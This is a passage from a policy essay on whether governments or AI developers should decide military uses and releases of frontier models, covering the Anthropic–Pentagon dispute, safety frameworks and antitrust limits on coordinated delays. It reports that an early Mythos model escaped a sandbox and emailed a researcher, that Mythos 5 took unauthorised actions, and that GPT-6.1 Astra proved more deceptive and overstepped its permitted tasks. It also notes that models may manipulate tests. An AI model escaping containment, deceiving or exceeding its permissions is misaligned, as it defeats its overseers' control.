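The supplier's influence is harder to remove when it comes from training, because it stays in the model after the sale. The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a set of principles that includes respect for privacy and political freedom. The court also found that restrictions within the model had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Every developer has to train its model to behave in some way, so officials cannot avoid this influence by choosing another supplier. They can only test for it or ask for a version trained differently.

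Luckey also said that somebody could probably have obtained "something equivalent to those policies" by negotiating more tactfully, according to Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026). This weakens the argument from principle because, if he is right, the Department was willing to accept some private limits and objected partly to how Anthropic asked for them.

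### When Congress has not decided

Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Department, called Anthropic's position "undemocratic". As Lawfare reports, he said that Congress writes bills, the president signs them and agencies comply, so no company should "dictate a new set of policies above and beyond what Congress has passed."

But Congress has passed very little on these uses. Alan Rozenshtein, a legal scholar who later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, argued that ad hoc haggling was replacing legislation (Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*). In a Lawfare podcast he added that the Department can change its own guidelines, so a contract that refers to them may protect a company less than it expects. Where Congress has not legislated, a company that accepts "any lawful use" is mostly deferring to the executive branch's rules.

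A defender of the Department could reply that Congress has in effect decided by staying silent, since it funds the military every year and could have banned autonomous weapons. The president is also elected. However, bills fail for many reasons, and many members of Congress may never have considered what a frontier model can do. The absence of a ban shows that a use is legal, but it is poor evidence that the public's representatives have weighed the danger and accepted it.

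The law can also fall behind technology. When he refused the clause, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that agencies can lawfully buy personal data and that AI makes it practical to analyse that data on a huge scale. Critics soon raised the same example against OpenAI's contract.

Some invented figures show how much this could change. Suppose an analyst needs a working day to profile one person. A team of 1,000 analysts, each working 250 days a year, would need 1,200 years to profile 300 million Americans. If a model could do the same work for a dollar a person, profiling all of them would cost $300 million. The law would be the same in both cases, but mass surveillance would be practical only in the second.

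Ben Thompson, the technology analyst who writes Stratechery, largely accepts this point. He thinks many apparent safeguards against surveillance existed only because surveillance took effort, which AI removes. But he thinks the remedy is new law and stronger oversight, and that letting an unelected executive decide would lead to a more despotic future. This is the best reply to the complaint about outdated law. A legislature can hear from everyone affected, and its rules apply to every supplier, whereas Anthropic's limits stop applying once the Department switches to a competitor.

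The reply does not settle what a company should do before a new law passes. The starting position matters because it is harder to take a power from the president than to give him one. If a company's limit stands, the government can buy elsewhere or ask Congress for a law that the president will sign. If the government already has the power, a president who wants to keep it can veto any restriction. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so 34 of the 100 senators can block an override.

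O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, proposes requiring the executive branch to get congressional approval before it uses advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse. If Congress did not act, a deployment would be blocked instead of permitted, as it is now. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* examines the safeguards that some other proposals made by members of Congress this year would add to military targeting.

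A company can therefore set a temporary limit in a contract and still respect elected government, provided that it states the limit openly and gives way when Congress legislates. The case for such a limit is weaker if Congress has debated the restricted use and deliberately allowed it.

### The argument from power

In March 2026 Thompson set out a different argument, which he called "much more basic and brutal" than Luckey's. It does not depend on whether American democracy works well. Its steps are roughly these:

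1. Some technologies, such as nuclear weapons, are powerful enough to limit what even the strongest state can do.
2. Frontier AI is becoming one of these technologies.
3. No state will tolerate a private organisation within its reach that controls such a technology and claims independence from the state.
4. A developer that insists on the final say over how its models may be used is claiming that independence.
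5. Therefore, either the developer will give up the final say, or the state will destroy it or remove its leader.

Thompson took the nuclear comparison from Amodei, who in January had likened selling advanced AI chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Amodei was talking about exports, and Thompson asked what would follow if the comparison were literally true. He wrote that the United States can bomb Iran but cannot safely bomb North Korea, which already has nuclear weapons. A company with comparable power, he argued, could restrict American action in the same way. He acknowledged that models were not yet that powerful then, so his argument concerns where the technology is heading.

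### How far the nuclear analogy holds

North Korea can deter an attack because it can retaliate, whereas a developer that refuses to supply a model makes no such threat and leaves the military with all the forces it had before. The comparison would be closer if a developer could use its models against the state, for instance by disabling power grids, which is easier to imagine now that models rival expert hackers. Even then, the government could cut off the data centres, chips and electricity the developer would depend on. Thompson himself notes that Anthropic relies on cloud services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all of which have military contracts.

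The Department of War could also turn to OpenAI, Google and others for frontier models, whereas a country with a single bomb-maker would have to accept that company's terms. The third premise is most persuasive if one developer gains a long lead over the rest.

Unlike nuclear warheads, frontier models have ordinary customers all over the world, both businesses and individuals. A government would hurt its own economy by destroying a leading developer, so it has a reason to tolerate more independence from one than it would from a private maker of warheads.

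Thompson's views on open models are hard to reconcile with the analogy to nuclear weapons. He argues that AI will spread anyway and that the best defence against AI is more AI, so openly available models are ultimately safer. Few people would say the same of nuclear weapons. If AI were comparable, a state would have to suppress open models long before it turned to the terms of Anthropic's contract.

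The history of nuclear power also suggests that a company can be regulated and keep some independence, an outcome that Thompson's choice between subservience and destruction leaves out. After the Second World War, Congress put atomic energy under a civilian commission, and in 1954 it allowed private companies to run reactors under licence. A licensed company, which is a regulated firm in the sense used earlier, must obey the regulator but can still shut down its reactor when it thinks the plant is unsafe.

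The analogy therefore suggests that governments will insist on some control over the companies that make AI if it becomes a decisive source of military power, but not that they will insist on deciding every use of it.

### What the prediction does and does not justify

Events since March only partly fit the prediction, because Anthropic has so far been neither subservient nor destroyed. The government tried to cut it off from much of its business, and in June restricted exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Masnick (2026) described as treating AI like weapons. Anthropic obeyed the export order but has kept its two limits on military use. Amodei still runs the company, and a federal judge blocked the broadest measures against it. Officials were discussing Mythos with Anthropic while fighting it in court.

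Thompson could fairly reply that the real test will come with stronger models, but that makes his prediction hard to disprove until then. The government also probably did not act in February for the reason he gives. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote at the time that the administration thought AI progress had begun to level off in the summer of 2025. Officials who believed that were unlikely to see Anthropic as a future rival to the armed forces.

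Even if the prediction is right, it does not settle who ought to decide. A shopkeeper may be wise to pay a gang for protection, but this does not give the gang a right to the money. Similarly, a government may be wrong to threaten a developer with ruin even if the developer is wise to give way.

Thompson would need another premise to reach a conclusion about what ought to happen. It could be that a violent or ruinous conflict between a state and a developer would be so harmful that the developer should avoid it. That would justify yielding to any government strong enough to win, including a dictatorship. Or it could be that elected officials have a better claim to power than executives do, which is Luckey's argument. Thompson agrees with Luckey and says he would rather the US government hold this power than Amodei. But then the argument from legitimacy justifies the conclusion, and the nuclear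 analogy only shows why the question matters.

### Ball's reply

Ball published an opposing essay, *Clawed*, in Hyperdimensional the same month. According to the Hoover Institution, he had been the main staff author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, so he was not an obvious critic. He concedes that "it does not sound right" for private companies to limit how the military uses technology, but points out that thousands of them do. A satellite internet company may forbid use of its service in certain countries, and a fighter jet's maker may certify it only for certain conditions.

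Ball distinguishes technical limits from policy limits. A manufacturer that says a jet is not certified above a certain altitude is describing its product, but if it says "you may not fly this jet" above that altitude, it is giving the military an order. Ball thinks Anthropic's limits felt more like orders, and that the military should probably not accept such terms. But he sees the limit on autonomous weapons as close to a technical one, since Anthropic based it on what current models can reliably do. He also doubts that anyone could write the distinction into a law that would work in every case.

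Ball and Luckey are both uneasy about private companies making military policy by contract, but they differ over what the government may do when a company refuses. Ball argues that the Department should have cancelled the contract, said publicly that it would not accept policy limits, and written a purchasing rule to stop its other contractors from accepting them. This would have kept Anthropic's terms out of classified military work without threatening its other business.

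Ball regards the wider threat as an attack on private property. He imagines the military asking Google to sell it everyone's individual search records and threatening to designate the company a supply chain risk if it objected. Google would be paid, but it could not set the terms or refuse the sale. Ball also expects such threats to make investors demand higher returns from AI companies and to push foreign governments towards developing their own models.

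The property argument supports a company's right to refuse a sale without ruinous punishment, but not a right to decide how much danger the public must accept, since owners of chemical plants and airlines also have to obey safety rules.

Ball answers the argument from legitimacy more fundamentally, by denying that government control is the same as democratic control. He thinks the gap between them has widened. Passing a law is the proper way to set policy, he writes, but in practice it has become "increasingly a joke", so everyone looks for another route. This is a serious objection to treating whatever the executive branch wants as the will of the people. But his essay weakens the case for automatic deference more than it strengthens the case for private authority, because he does not identify another institution that represents the public better, and a company's leadership is further from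 the voters than even a badly functioning Congress.

### Four kinds of deference

"The government" can mean Congress, a regulator, the president or the official who negotiates a contract. They can want different things, and the two arguments support deferring to some of them more than others.

| Deference to | What the developer follows | Support from legitimacy | Support from power |
|---|---|---|---|
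| A statute | Rules that Congress has passed | Strong, because elected members vote on them in public | Depends on whether the executive enforces them |
| A regulator | Limits that a public body sets under a statute | Fairly strong if Congress defined its task and courts can review its decisions | Depends on whether it can stop a developer |
| A president | Orders from the White House | Strong for commanding the armed forces, weaker where Congress has set limits | Strong, because the president commands the forces |
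| A procurement officer | Terms of a particular contract | Weak without instructions from Congress or senior officials | Weak, because the officer can usually only buy elsewhere |

Under the argument from legitimacy, a statute takes priority over a president who exceeds it, whereas the argument from power favours whoever can actually use force. Supporters of the Department often switch between the two. Michael appealed to Congress. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports that after the April ruling in the Department's favour, the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, said control belonged to the commander in chief, not to a technology company.

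Hwang and Roland argued in *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, which Ball and others joined, that Congress had given the Department substantial power over supply chain risks but had also set procedures and conditions for using it. On this view, a court that enforces such conditions against a secretary defers to elected government, because it is following the statute. The D.C. Circuit nevertheless ruled for the Department. Only Judge Lin in California ruled against Hegseth, applying the separate conditions in § 3252.

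A statute limits a president only if someone can enforce it. An article in the Yale Journal on Regulation's online forum criticises three panels of the D.C. Circuit for blocking some constitutional claims when the underlying complaint was that the executive had exceeded a statute. If courts refuse to hear such complaints, a developer that intends to defer to Congress may in practice defer to the president.

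Procurement officers have the weakest claim, yet many of the rules for military AI come from contracts. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, calls this "regulation by contract" and considers it profoundly inadequate. These rules can also affect civilians. According to Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026), the Department is the federal government's largest technology buyer, so its requirements can become general rules for the industry.

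Contracting staff may also lack the time to use this influence well. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, an analysis of the Pentagon's AI strategy, warns that retirements, buyouts and job cuts have reduced the workforce just as the strategy gives it more discretion.

The ordinary purchasing rules don't require a supplier to accept every lawful use either. The federal government most often buys AI as commercial software, under rules designed for buying on commercial terms, according to Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). A company that offers the military its usual restrictions may be following the existing rules, even if the Department would like different ones.

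### When a company wants to be more cautious than the law

A company that wants to take more risk than the law allows has no good answer to the argument from legitimacy, because it would be overruling elected representatives and exposing other people to a danger those representatives had prohibited. The argument is weaker against a company that wants to take less risk, because a law that permits something does not usually require anyone to do it. A drug company, for example, can withdraw a legal medicine it considers too dangerous without overruling Congress.

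Luckey's objection to companies "going beyond the law" is therefore too broad, because it would make every voluntary safety measure look undemocratic. When OpenAI paused part of its training in 2026, it did not stop officials from carrying out any decision they had made. The same is true of a developer that adds a stricter filter to its public model or delays a release, unless the government has lawfully ordered otherwise.

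The objection is stronger when the company's caution restricts the government's own operations. If the military relies on a model and cannot quickly replace it, a new refusal may leave soldiers in danger. The refusal then reduces one risk by increasing another. Officials are responsible for weighing the two, and they may know things about the operation that the company does not.

Caution can also affect the public when a developer has no close competitor. If only one company has a model that can find a dangerous flaw in hospital software, and it withholds the model because criminals might misuse it, hospitals remain exposed for longer. The company is then making a decision about public danger, although it has sold nothing and broken no law. The argument from legitimacy would support a law that gives a public body some say in such a case, but not leaving the decision to whichever official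 is negotiating a contract.

On the argument from power, however, a developer that withheld its best model from everyone else but kept using it internally would be gaining a capability the state lacked, even if it was acting responsibly. If Thompson is right, a government would find this more threatening than an ordinary release. A cautious developer might then face the most pressure just when it has the best reason to wait, unless the government can access the model and judge the danger for itself.

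## The developer as its own authority on risk

Companies still decide whether most frontier models are safe enough to release. Governments can object, as the US government did over Fable 5, but usually after a developer's executives have made their decision. Defenders of this arrangement mainly argue that developers know their models best and should not have to supply something they believe is dangerous. How well it works depends on how companies reach their decisions and who inside them can block a release.

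### From testing to release

The leading developers follow roughly the same steps before a major release:

1. Staff test whether the model can do dangerous things, such as plan a cyberattack, and whether it deceives people or exceeds its instructions.
2. They compare the results with the capability thresholds in the company's safety framework.
3. If the model has crossed a threshold, or may soon cross one, engineers add safeguards and test those too.
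4. Senior people decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
5. The company publishes a system card, which is a report on the model's abilities, faults and safeguards.

Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes a lot of judgement. Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research is crossed if a model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress. In July 2026 the company added that a model that dramatically speeds up research does not cross the threshold if other sources of progress have slowed and overall progress stays level. Anthropic decided in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached an earlier version of this threshold, but admitted that such assessments were "more subjective than we would like".

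Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, calls its thresholds critical capability levels and sets an alert that goes off before a model reaches them, so that staff have time to prepare. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the alert for cyberattacks. Google released the model, sped up its work on safeguards and warned that a new version might reach the critical level within months.

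The companies give the final decision to different people:

| Developer | Who can block a release | Who can rewrite the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The board, after consulting the Trust |
| OpenAI | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group; the board can reverse the decision | Company leadership, advised by the same group |
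| Google DeepMind | Internal governance councils | Google itself |

Anthropic's Trust helps choose the company's directors. The Trust and the board must both approve a decision to go ahead if it relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models make the extra risk small. In other cases, they learn of the decision after the two executives have made it. The policy does not specify what happens if the executives disagree.

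Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders can accept a risk that their safety advisers consider too high, although the board can overrule that decision. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) calls for an internal review of a "safety case", a structured argument that the risks are manageable, before the company launches a model that has reached a critical level.

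More junior staff can also stop work in progress. Since August, OpenAI has run detectors on its most capable models during training and testing. If a model seems to have broken through a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

### How developers have changed their rules

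| Date | Developer | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | May relax its requirements if a rival releases a risky model | Looser |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Excludes sophisticated insiders from a security standard | Looser |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Extends safety reviews to some large internal uses | Tighter |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Drops its promise to pause alone, adds regular risk reports | Looser on stopping, tighter on disclosure |
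| April 2026 | Anthropic | Lets the Trust demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Tighter |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Guarantees the full risk reports to at least 200 staff instead of all regular-clearance staff | Less internal disclosure |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Requires monitoring of far more training and testing | Tighter |

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable safeguards, having previously ruled out anything above "medium". The change was smaller than it sounds because the old rating took safeguards into account, while the new one describes the model's abilities before engineers add them. The clause about rivals was more significant. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), before making an adjustment under it, the company would confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment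 publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met those conditions.

Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to. It argued that criminals were more likely to misuse the model by bypassing its filters than by recruiting an employee to steal it. This may well be right, but revising the standard just before having to meet it invites suspicion.

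Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, explained the February 2026 rewrite by saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI*. The research institute GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest than to leave in place a promise it would not keep, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

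Across these revisions, developers have promised to monitor and disclose more, but have attached more conditions to their promises to stop. They have sometimes acted more cautiously than their written rules required.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic finished Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. During testing, an early version escaped a closed environment, gained access to the internet and emailed the researcher in charge. Anthropic announced in the model's system card that it would not make the model generally available, and that this decision did not stem from the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

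The company's leaders therefore chose to be more careful than their framework required. Their decision is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up an important release voluntarily. It is also a reason to worry about the framework, under which different leaders could have released the same model to everyone.

Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to companies that maintain widely used software. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 other organisations also received access, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws by June. In choosing the partners, Anthropic also decided whose software would be repaired first.

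The government's part in these choices grew over the next three months:

- **Before the launch,** Anthropic briefed senior officials on what the model could do, as it told Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*.
- **By the start of May,** the White House had objected to a plan to add about 70 companies, which would have brought the total to roughly 120, as reported in The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.
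- **On June 2,** Anthropic announced that it would add about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, after several weeks of work with the government and others.
- **On June 26,** after the order that shut down the successor model, Mythos 5, the Commerce Department allowed its release to "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported.

Officials objected in May partly because they feared misuse. They also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more companies without hindering the government's own access, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). A government that wants to use a model has its own interest in who else receives it.

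By the end of June, Anthropic was restoring Mythos 5 to a group of government-approved American organisations and still coordinating with officials over the rest. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, DW reported.

In late April Anthropic began investigating reports that a small group in a private online forum had gained access to the model despite the restrictions on access. Outsiders could check whether Anthropic was following its own policy only because the company had published it. The post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that Anthropic missed the policy's deadline for publishing an analysis of how the new model changed its earlier risk assessment.

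### GPT-6.1 Astra and the models that stay inside

OpenAI made a similar decision in September 2026, when it shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was allowed to do.

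OpenAI gave up a product it had planned to sell within weeks, which is stronger evidence of self-restraint than a safety framework. In August, its leaders had tightened their requirements for evidence of aligned behaviour, and they appear to have applied them. However, outsiders do not know what score the model needed or how far short it fell. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Outsiders also cannot tell how much of the improvement came from a safer model and how much, if any, came from a change in the standard.

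Anthropic has delayed its work twice since the summer. It paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents involving its AI agents, including unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). On November 30, Amodei announced a second delay, of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he had postponed the next model's training, while *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a delay to its release. The difference matters because a trained model can do harm inside the company before its release.

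Some employees doubt that such delays are enough. On November 24, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to contain or control them in tests. Some insiders thought engineers could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop.

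The report does not establish how many employees hold these views, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a journalist. But these employees have seen models that regulators and customers have not. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would protect the public from misuse by customers, but it would leave the developer with a powerful tool that few outsiders could examine. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

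### The argument from expertise

The first argument for leaving these decisions to developers is about knowledge:

1. A good decision about a model requires detailed knowledge of its abilities and safeguards.
2. The developer has more of this knowledge than anyone else.
3. The government lacks the staff and speed to catch up before the decision is due.
4. Therefore, the developer should decide.

Developers have a large advantage in staff. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on its safeguards by moving staff from other teams. By late November it was transferring more than 100 employees into safety and security work. Few government agencies could find that many specialists so quickly.

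But developers miss things too. Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that Anthropic had missed. A developer's advantage may also shrink as models improve. Anthropic warns that its models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests, and might eventually do much of the research its risk assessments depend on.

The government's record on speed is mixed. It acted against Fable 5 within three days of the launch, and the Commerce Department's testing centre examined the old and new safeguards before the month ended. But with earlier access, officials might have known before issuing the order that weaker models could do much the same. Anthropic has since promised the government early access, staff and computing power for its tests. This would help, but it makes the government's evaluators partly dependent on the company they are evaluating.

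Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. Knowing a model well helps someone estimate its risk, but it does not settle how much risk other people should bear. The argument is a stronger case for giving developers the main role in testing, and requiring regulators to listen to them, than for giving them the final decision.

### The argument from conscience

Another argument begins with moral responsibility:

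1. A firm shares responsibility for serious harm that it knowingly makes possible.
2. Government approval does not remove all of that responsibility.
3. Nobody should have to take part in what they reasonably believe is a serious wrong.
4. Therefore, a developer may refuse to supply a model that it believes is too dangerous.

Most people accept something like this for individuals. A chemist who believes a customer will use a compound to poison people should refuse to sell it even if the sale is legal.

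The argument applies only to refusals, because a developer's clear conscience does not protect the people a release endangers. Like the argument from legitimacy, it does not support a company that wants to be less careful than the government.

It is also unclear whose conscience counts. A few executives at OpenAI and Anthropic make the decision, and the engineers who build the model may think it too cautious or too permissive. If conscience justifies a company's refusal to supply the government, it should also justify an engineer's refusal to work on a model that the company wants to release. An engineer can resign, but this seldom stops the project.

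Like the government contractor defence, the word "knowingly" gives a firm a reason not to look for dangers. A better version of the premise would hold developers responsible for dangers that reasonable testing would have revealed. Someone other than the developer would then have to judge whether the testing was reasonable.

Refusing can also do harm, as in the earlier example of the hospital software flaw, so a company cannot avoid responsibility by choosing the more cautious option.

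### Money and competitors

The executives who decide whether a model is safe also gain from selling it. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026, which gave its leaders a new group of investors to satisfy. When the evidence about a model's safety is unclear, as it usually is, this conflict of interest gives executives a reason to prefer the interpretation that permits a release, though it does not prove that any decision was wrong.

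Investors do not always punish caution. Anthropic's shares opened roughly 7% higher after Amodei announced the six-week delay. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially as the same announcement included other plans and followed a weekend of rumours about an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption. Investors might react differently to a longer delay that let a rival take Anthropic's customers.

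A developer can also benefit from exaggerating danger, since "too powerful to release" is an effective advertisement. The thousands of flaws that partners found suggest that the warning about Mythos had a factual basis. But the incentive to exaggerate is another reason for outsiders to check whether a company is overstating or understating risk.

Amodei argues that competition can improve safety through a "Race to the Top". Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, and some recruits choose the company because of it. He asks them to tell the employers they turned down why, and those employers then become more interested in adopting the practice. This could plausibly spread practices that recruits can see and rivals can copy easily, such as publishing a risk report. It is less likely to spread a long delay in training, because a rival that delayed could lose its place in the market.

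Amodei concedes that leading the field to influence it also speeds it up. Several prominent safety researchers have recently broken with Anthropic, some because they think it has pushed the industry towards models that build their own successors. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Anthropic's whole strategy depends on that assumption, and its leaders have the most to lose by giving it up.

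### Promises that a company can withdraw

Andrew Hall, a political economist who has helped design outside oversight for Meta, doubts that a company can restrain itself by writing down good principles. *The Enlightened Absolutists* (Hall, 2026) applies this criticism to the "constitution" that Anthropic uses to train Claude. Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces this document, and can rewrite it. Hall compares the company to Frederick the Great, the eighteenth-century Prussian king who supported religious tolerance and abolished torture, but whose successors did not have to share his values.

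Hall argues from constitutional history that a limit on power is effective only if different people hold different powers, the ruler loses something by breaking the rules, and the limit survives a change of leader. His example is England after the revolution of 1688. The Crown could no longer raise taxes or change the terms of its loans without Parliament, so lenders could trust the Crown's promises.

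The argument also applies to safety frameworks. About four weeks after Hall's essay appeared, Anthropic removed its promise to pause, and nobody outside the company could prevent it. Hall's argument holds even if Amodei is sincere, because a sincere leader may decide that circumstances have changed, and the next leader may care less.

The decisions on Mythos and GPT-6.1 Astra are only a partial answer to Hall. They show that leaders sometimes restrain themselves voluntarily, but not that the same leaders would do so if a delay threatened the company's survival.

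Hall proposes that Anthropic set up an external board of five to seven members with access to its safety tests and internal discussions. The board could delay any release by 90 days for an independent review, either by its own vote or after a petition from employees. The company alone could not dismiss the board or change its powers. If Anthropic feared falling behind, it could promise to accept such a board once OpenAI and Google DeepMind did the same.

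A board with the power to delay a release for 90 days would make a developer's promise much harder to break, but it would not make the decision democratic. Somebody would have to choose the board's members, and voters could not remove them. The delay could also do harm if the model would help repair dangerous software. Even so, the board would have much less power than an executive who can approve a release, because it could only delay one.

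### What boards, auditors and employees can repair

A board can dismiss a reckless chief executive, which no regulator can easily do. But directors depend on managers for most of their information, and shareholders expect them to protect the company's value. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the public interest against shareholders' financial interests, but generally only shareholders can sue them for getting the balance wrong. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed eventually to choose a majority of the directors, which would give it influence over the company's leadership but no general power to stop a release.

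Anthropic's outside reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff. They can publish their disagreements, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct, as long as they protect confidential information. Such reviewers could expose a weak argument that Anthropic's own staff had overlooked.

Anthropic must get a full outside review of a risk report only when a model has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the report leaves out important information. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for one. The reviewers receive the report after executives have approved it and have 30 days to comment, so the company may act before they finish. A separate yearly review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were sensible. Anthropic does not have to follow the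 reviewers' advice in either case.

Evaluators who work inside a company could notice problems earlier. Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to do the same. These evaluators could greatly reduce the government's disadvantage in knowledge if they were free to share their findings with a regulator.

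A developer's employees may recognise a danger months before anyone else. Under Anthropic's policy, staff can report a suspected breach anonymously, and the company promises not to retaliate. A report about the Responsible Scaling Officer can go to a member of the board. The company also says it will not use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

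These channels work best when someone has broken a rule. An employee who thinks a decision is reckless but allowed by the policy has no breach to report, and the policy leaves many decisions to executives' judgement. Employees may also hold back because they own shares, fear for their careers or cannot explain their concerns without revealing confidential information. They can warn the public, as some did through Axios, but they cannot halt a release unless the company gives them that power.

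### Why competitors cannot simply agree to slow down

A developer that fears losing customers by delaying a release could ask its rivals to delay too. Suppose two developers each have a new model. If both release now, each earns $10 billion. If both wait six weeks to improve their safeguards, each earns $9 billion. If only one waits, it earns $5 billion and its rival earns $14 billion.

Suppose also that the chance of a disaster is 2% if both release now, 1.5% if one waits and 1% if both wait, and that a disaster would cost each developer $200 billion. The table gives one developer's expected result in billions of dollars.

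| | Rival releases now | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Developer releases now | 10 − 4 = 6 | 14 − 3 = 11 |
| Developer waits | 5 − 3 = 2 | 9 − 2 = 7 |

Each developer does better by releasing now, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release, and each expects $6 billion. If both waited, each would expect $7 billion and the public would be safer. A binding agreement to wait would solve the problem.

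American antitrust law makes such an agreement risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually rule against competitors who agree to limit what they sell, because these limits tend to enrich the firms at their customers' expense. A customer paying for the best available model could see an agreed delay in the same way.

On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The subscribers have to show that there was an agreement, because each company may slow down by its own choice. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar behaviour by competitors is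 not enough by itself to show one. Public endorsements of the same idea by several executives are weaker evidence than a private deal on release dates, but a plaintiff could argue that the executives reached an agreement through those statements.

An agreement between competitors may break antitrust law even if its motive is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding among themselves and argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because it amounted to saying that competition itself was harmful. Developers who agreed to delay their models because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

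Narrower cooperation is easier to defend. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, the techniques that bypass a model's safeguards. The draft scale scores a jailbreak on how much ability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily others could find it. A shared scale helps every company set priorities while leaving each to decide when to sell its models.

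Anthropic's policy also contains promises that depend on its rivals. For example, if there is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case for that model's safety, Anthropic will delay its own models until it meets the same standard. Anthropic makes this promise unilaterally, which helps it legally. But the more precisely companies announce what they would do if others did the same, as Hall recommends, the more their announcements may look like negotiations.

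Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Most antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would let companies share warnings and testing methods with more confidence, while an exemption could also protect established developers that used safety as an excuse to hold back new competitors.

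Companies are generally allowed to lobby together for a law, even one that would restrict competition. If a law made every developer wait, developers would not need a private agreement to do so. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own.

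## How current laws and agreements divide the decision

A legal waiting period like the one Amodei proposes would take a decision about risk away from developers. Most current laws leave such decisions to the developer. They require it to set its own limit on catastrophic risk, publish that limit and keep to it, and they let public bodies check whether it has done so. In the United States, federal officials also test models before release, but only under voluntary agreements.

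### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators more power over frontier models than any American state law does. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

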